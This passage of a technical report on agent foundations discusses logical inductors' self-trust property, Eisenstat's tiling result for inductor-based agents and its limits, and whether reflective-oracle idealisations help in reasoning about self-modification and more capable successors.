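A logical inductor learns to expect that its later prices will be better than its present ones. Let *m* be a later day, such as 2*n*, and let φ be a sentence from a list that an efficient program can produce, one for each day. The *self-trust* property states that, as *n* grows, this comes to hold up to an error that tends to zero:

> Pₙ(φ is true and Pₘ(φ) > *p*) ≥ *p* × Pₙ(Pₘ(φ) > *p*)

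Here Pₙ is a price on day *n* and Pₘ a price on day *m*. For example, conditional on its later price for φ being above 80 cents, the market already gives φ a probability of at least about 80%. The exact theorem blurs the threshold *p* slightly, for the same reason that traders must respond smoothly. By a related theorem, today's price approaches today's expectation of the later price.

Suppose that φ is "the successor passes its millionth safety test". The market has no time today to work out the result, but it prices the possible results of its own later calculation:

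| Later price of φ | Probability today | Contribution to today's price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Today's price should be about 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.67. If it is $0.55 instead, a trader can buy now and expect to sell later for about $0.67. The self-trust property with *p* = 0.8 requires only that the first row contribute at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and it contributes 0.45.

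The Löbian obstacle never arises because the agent does not prove that its later prices are right. The agent also does not foresee what the later calculation will conclude. The inequality covers whatever price the later self may reach, so it is an abstract model of that self in the sense given at the start of this report.

However, the guarantee applies only in the limit. The market could set such prices $0.12 too low every day for a million days and then correct itself. A trader who bought one share a day would gain about $120,000, which is finite, so the market would still meet the criterion. An agent that has to approve a successor on day 1,000 cannot tell whether the market's prices have become reliable.

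The agent is still better off than one that reads an unfinished table from the search for a reflective oracle. No efficient strategy can find unlimited mistakes in the agent's sequence of interim prices, and the prices eventually account for their own later revisions. An unfinished table has no comparable connection to the answers that replace it. This advantage takes a lot of computing time, since the algorithm has to outdo all efficient traders and is not efficient itself. Wyeth similarly complains that the best current proposals for agents that assign probabilities to uncertain computations beat every polynomial-time rule of thumb but take exponential time.

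### A tiling result for logical inductors

Self-trust is about sentences, but an agent that might rewrite itself must also trust its later actions. Sam Eisenstat found a tiling result of this kind for an agent that makes decisions with a logical inductor.

Each day the agent takes one of two actions, 0 or 1. A program calculates the agent's utility from the infinite sequence of all its actions. The utility function must be *continuous*, meaning a long enough beginning of the sequence determines the utility to any desired accuracy. This rules out the goal in the procrastination paradox, because after any number of days without pressing the button, the utility could still be either 0 or 1.

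Continuity also means that later actions matter less and less, so the loss from any change of plan trivially tends to zero. Eisenstat's result therefore uses a rescaled utility, which stretches the remaining range so that decisions on day 20 count as much as those on day 1.

The agent takes the action with the higher expected rescaled utility, assuming that it will choose its own later actions. Let B be any efficient program that lists actions without looking at the world or at the agent's prices. For a fixed number of steps *k*, the result states that

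> the expected gain from letting B choose the next *k* actions, instead of choosing them oneself, tends to zero or becomes negative.

So the agent eventually sees no appreciable benefit in handing over to B for *k* steps. This result mainly assumes that the agent learns to value "whatever I do next" as highly as the particular action it will in fact choose. For example, if its best action looks worth 0.7, "whatever I do next" must also look worth 0.7. This premise resembles the faith in joint argmax that Demski and colleagues assume for updateless agents. It must hold even when B chose up to *k* of the preceding actions, and an efficient program must be able to bound how quickly the two values converge.

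The proof extends the agent's trust one step at a time:

1. The agent can work out B's action for today, and by its own decision rule its chosen action looks at least as good. It therefore trusts itself over B for one step.
2. Suppose that it trusts itself over B for *j* steps, and consider letting B choose *j* + 1 actions. The agent's present expectation matches what it now expects to think after the first *j* of them.
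3. At that point, by the same decision rule and the premise, the later agent will value its own next action at least as highly as B's.
4. So *j* + 1 steps of B look no better than *j* steps of B followed by the agent's own choice. By the supposition in step 2, these look no better than the agent's own choices throughout.

### Where the proof resists extension

Step 1 works only because B is simple enough for the agent to calculate B's actions in advance. If B responds to its surroundings, the agent would have to simulate those surroundings too. If B consults the agent's future prices, the agent cannot know what B will do. The result therefore shows that the agent prefers itself to programs whose actions it can fully calculate, but not that it would trust a successor as capable as itself, which is the case that the Vingean principle makes hard.

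The number of steps in the proof has to stay fixed for a different reason. Each step adds a small error. If the error on day *n* is 1/*n*, five steps on day 1,000 add up to 0.005, which is negligible. But if the number of steps also grows to *n*, the total stays at 1. So if a goal gets further away as *n* grows, the agent may be sure that it would reach the goal by continuing and still not start, because its small doubts at each step about whether it will continue add up.

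The form of the utility function also excludes many problems that interest decision theorists. Because utility depends only on actions, the agent can later recalculate what another action would have earned. This makes it a causal decision theorist, and it cannot represent a world that responds to predictions of its choice. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave untouched a second box containing a thousand dollars. This kind of agent learns to take both boxes, so it finds the closed one empty.

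An agent could evaluate a sequence of actions by supposing that it will take them and updating its beliefs. But if ten actions each have a probability of ½, the sequence has a probability of about 0.001. The update divides by this probability, so an error of 0.0005 in the number being divided becomes an error of about 0.5 in the estimated value.

An agent with limited resources may be unable to identify its own situation, because the number of possible histories doubles every day and efficient traders cannot be relied on to find the sentence that describes the actual one. The result avoids this problem by giving every trader a list of the agent's past actions. If the agent keeps only its recent actions and summarises the rest as "whatever I did", it can trust its later selves only about as far ahead as its memory lasts. A later self that has forgotten a switch to B will reason as though the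 switch never happened, so its opinion is no longer a reliable guide for the present self.

The premise can fail in an unfriendly environment. Suppose the environment simulates the agent, gives a reward of 0 for the action the agent takes, and would have given 1 for the other action. The agent cannot predict which action it will take, so each particular action looks worth about ½, but "whatever I do" is worth 0. If the environment keeps simulating the old program after the agent rewrites itself, the agent would benefit from replacing itself with almost any other program.

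Finally, the premise assumes that the agent accurately judges what it would do after actions it did not choose. Logical inductors usually learn the value of actions they take regularly, but they may never correct a mistake about one they never take. Replacing one's own source code is this kind of action, since few agents have the chance to do it often.

### An agent with nothing to gain from thinking

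Reflective oracles seem to leave out one reason for an agent to improve itself. An agent whose oracle returns every answer in one step has no use for a faster processor or a better search method. It would be indifferent between itself and a successor that thinks twice as fast but is otherwise identical. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, by contrast, counts the time it spends searching for proofs as a loss, so it has a reason to want a faster searcher.

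In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter came close to stating this objection in full. They write that the main serious limitation of reflective AIXI is its unbounded computation, "so it is not clear how it treats recursive self-improvement", and call this an interesting research question. Writing alone later that year, Wyeth was more definite, but about ordinary AIXI. He wrote that it "would not need to think about using bounded cognitive resources", or about using a calculator or a scratchpad. He credits Demski with persuading him of this.

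In the discussion of *World-models containing self-models*, Taylor objected that reflective oracles "don't have an obvious bounded analogue". When an agent with such an oracle predicts a smarter agent, "it is already able to see that smarter agent's distribution over actions". A limited agent cannot do this, and she thought a full theory would need to explain how a weak agent can reason about a strong one.

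Her point is a more serious problem for the study of successors. Fallenstein and Soares wanted to explain how an agent can reason about future versions far more intelligent than itself. But two machines that share a reflective oracle can each obtain the other's output probabilities with a few questions, so neither is more intelligent in the sense that matters here. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* describes the other agents in the environment as "of equal power".

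One participant in the discussion thought that Vadim Kosoy's optimal predictors, a set of mathematical tools, could play the role of reflective oracles for limited agents. He added that both are only tools for analysis, and that the actual algorithms would probably look more like a system that learns about itself along with everything else.

### How far idealisation helps

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* argues that the limits of real agents are no excuse for failing to solve the simpler, unlimited case first. It argues that someone who cannot describe how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power must be confused about the rules or about what it takes to play, and has no hope of building a practical program, even though such a method is a long way from Deep Blue.

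The comparison with chess suits reflective oracles in one respect. Even with a halting oracle, the contrary machine makes a definite forecast about itself impossible, so more computing power could never have removed the difficulty. Reflective oracles remove it by allowing random answers. Wyeth adds that some problems of agents within their environments don't come from limited computation. For example, radiation that flips bits in a robot's memory would disrupt its plans however fast it computed.

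The two approaches in this section give some evidence for his view. The problem of the swimmer who never learns that it would swim arises for agents with reflective oracles and also for agents with logical inductors, which are computable. With either predictor, an agent gets no feedback about actions it never takes. More computation does not solve this, so it was right to treat it as a separate problem in the idealised model.

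Chess is the same game whether or not the player has unlimited computation, but choosing a successor becomes a different problem. A large part of the question is whether better thinking is worth the computation it uses, and that no longer matters when computation is unlimited. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is smaller than its environment, so it can't store a detailed and accurate model of it and has to decide what to think about and what to remember. Both problems are among the obstacles to extending Eisenstat's result, but an agent that has a reflective oracle and takes its whole history into account faces neither.

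Wyeth also warns that the idealisation may have no single meaning. Every agent in a universe with limited computation is limited, so a theory of unlimited agents risks being "a theory of nothing". One can study what happens as computing power grows, but the result may depend on how it grows. The agent may come to simulate everything around it if its power grows a hundredfold while its environment's grows tenfold, but the environment may come to simulate the agent if those figures are reversed.

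He concludes that reflective oracles are a reasonable model of agents that reason about others of similar or lower intelligence. This covers reasoning about a copy, a later self with the same abilities, or a simpler helper. Wyeth and colleagues add that people probably should credit one another with roughly comparable computing power, and that any real chain of "she thinks that I think" must eventually stop. They offer reflective oracles as one possible model of how it stops. His conclusion does not cover a successor built to be much more capable than its designer. For that case, logical induction has so far provided trust in later prices, but not in the actions of a stronger agent.
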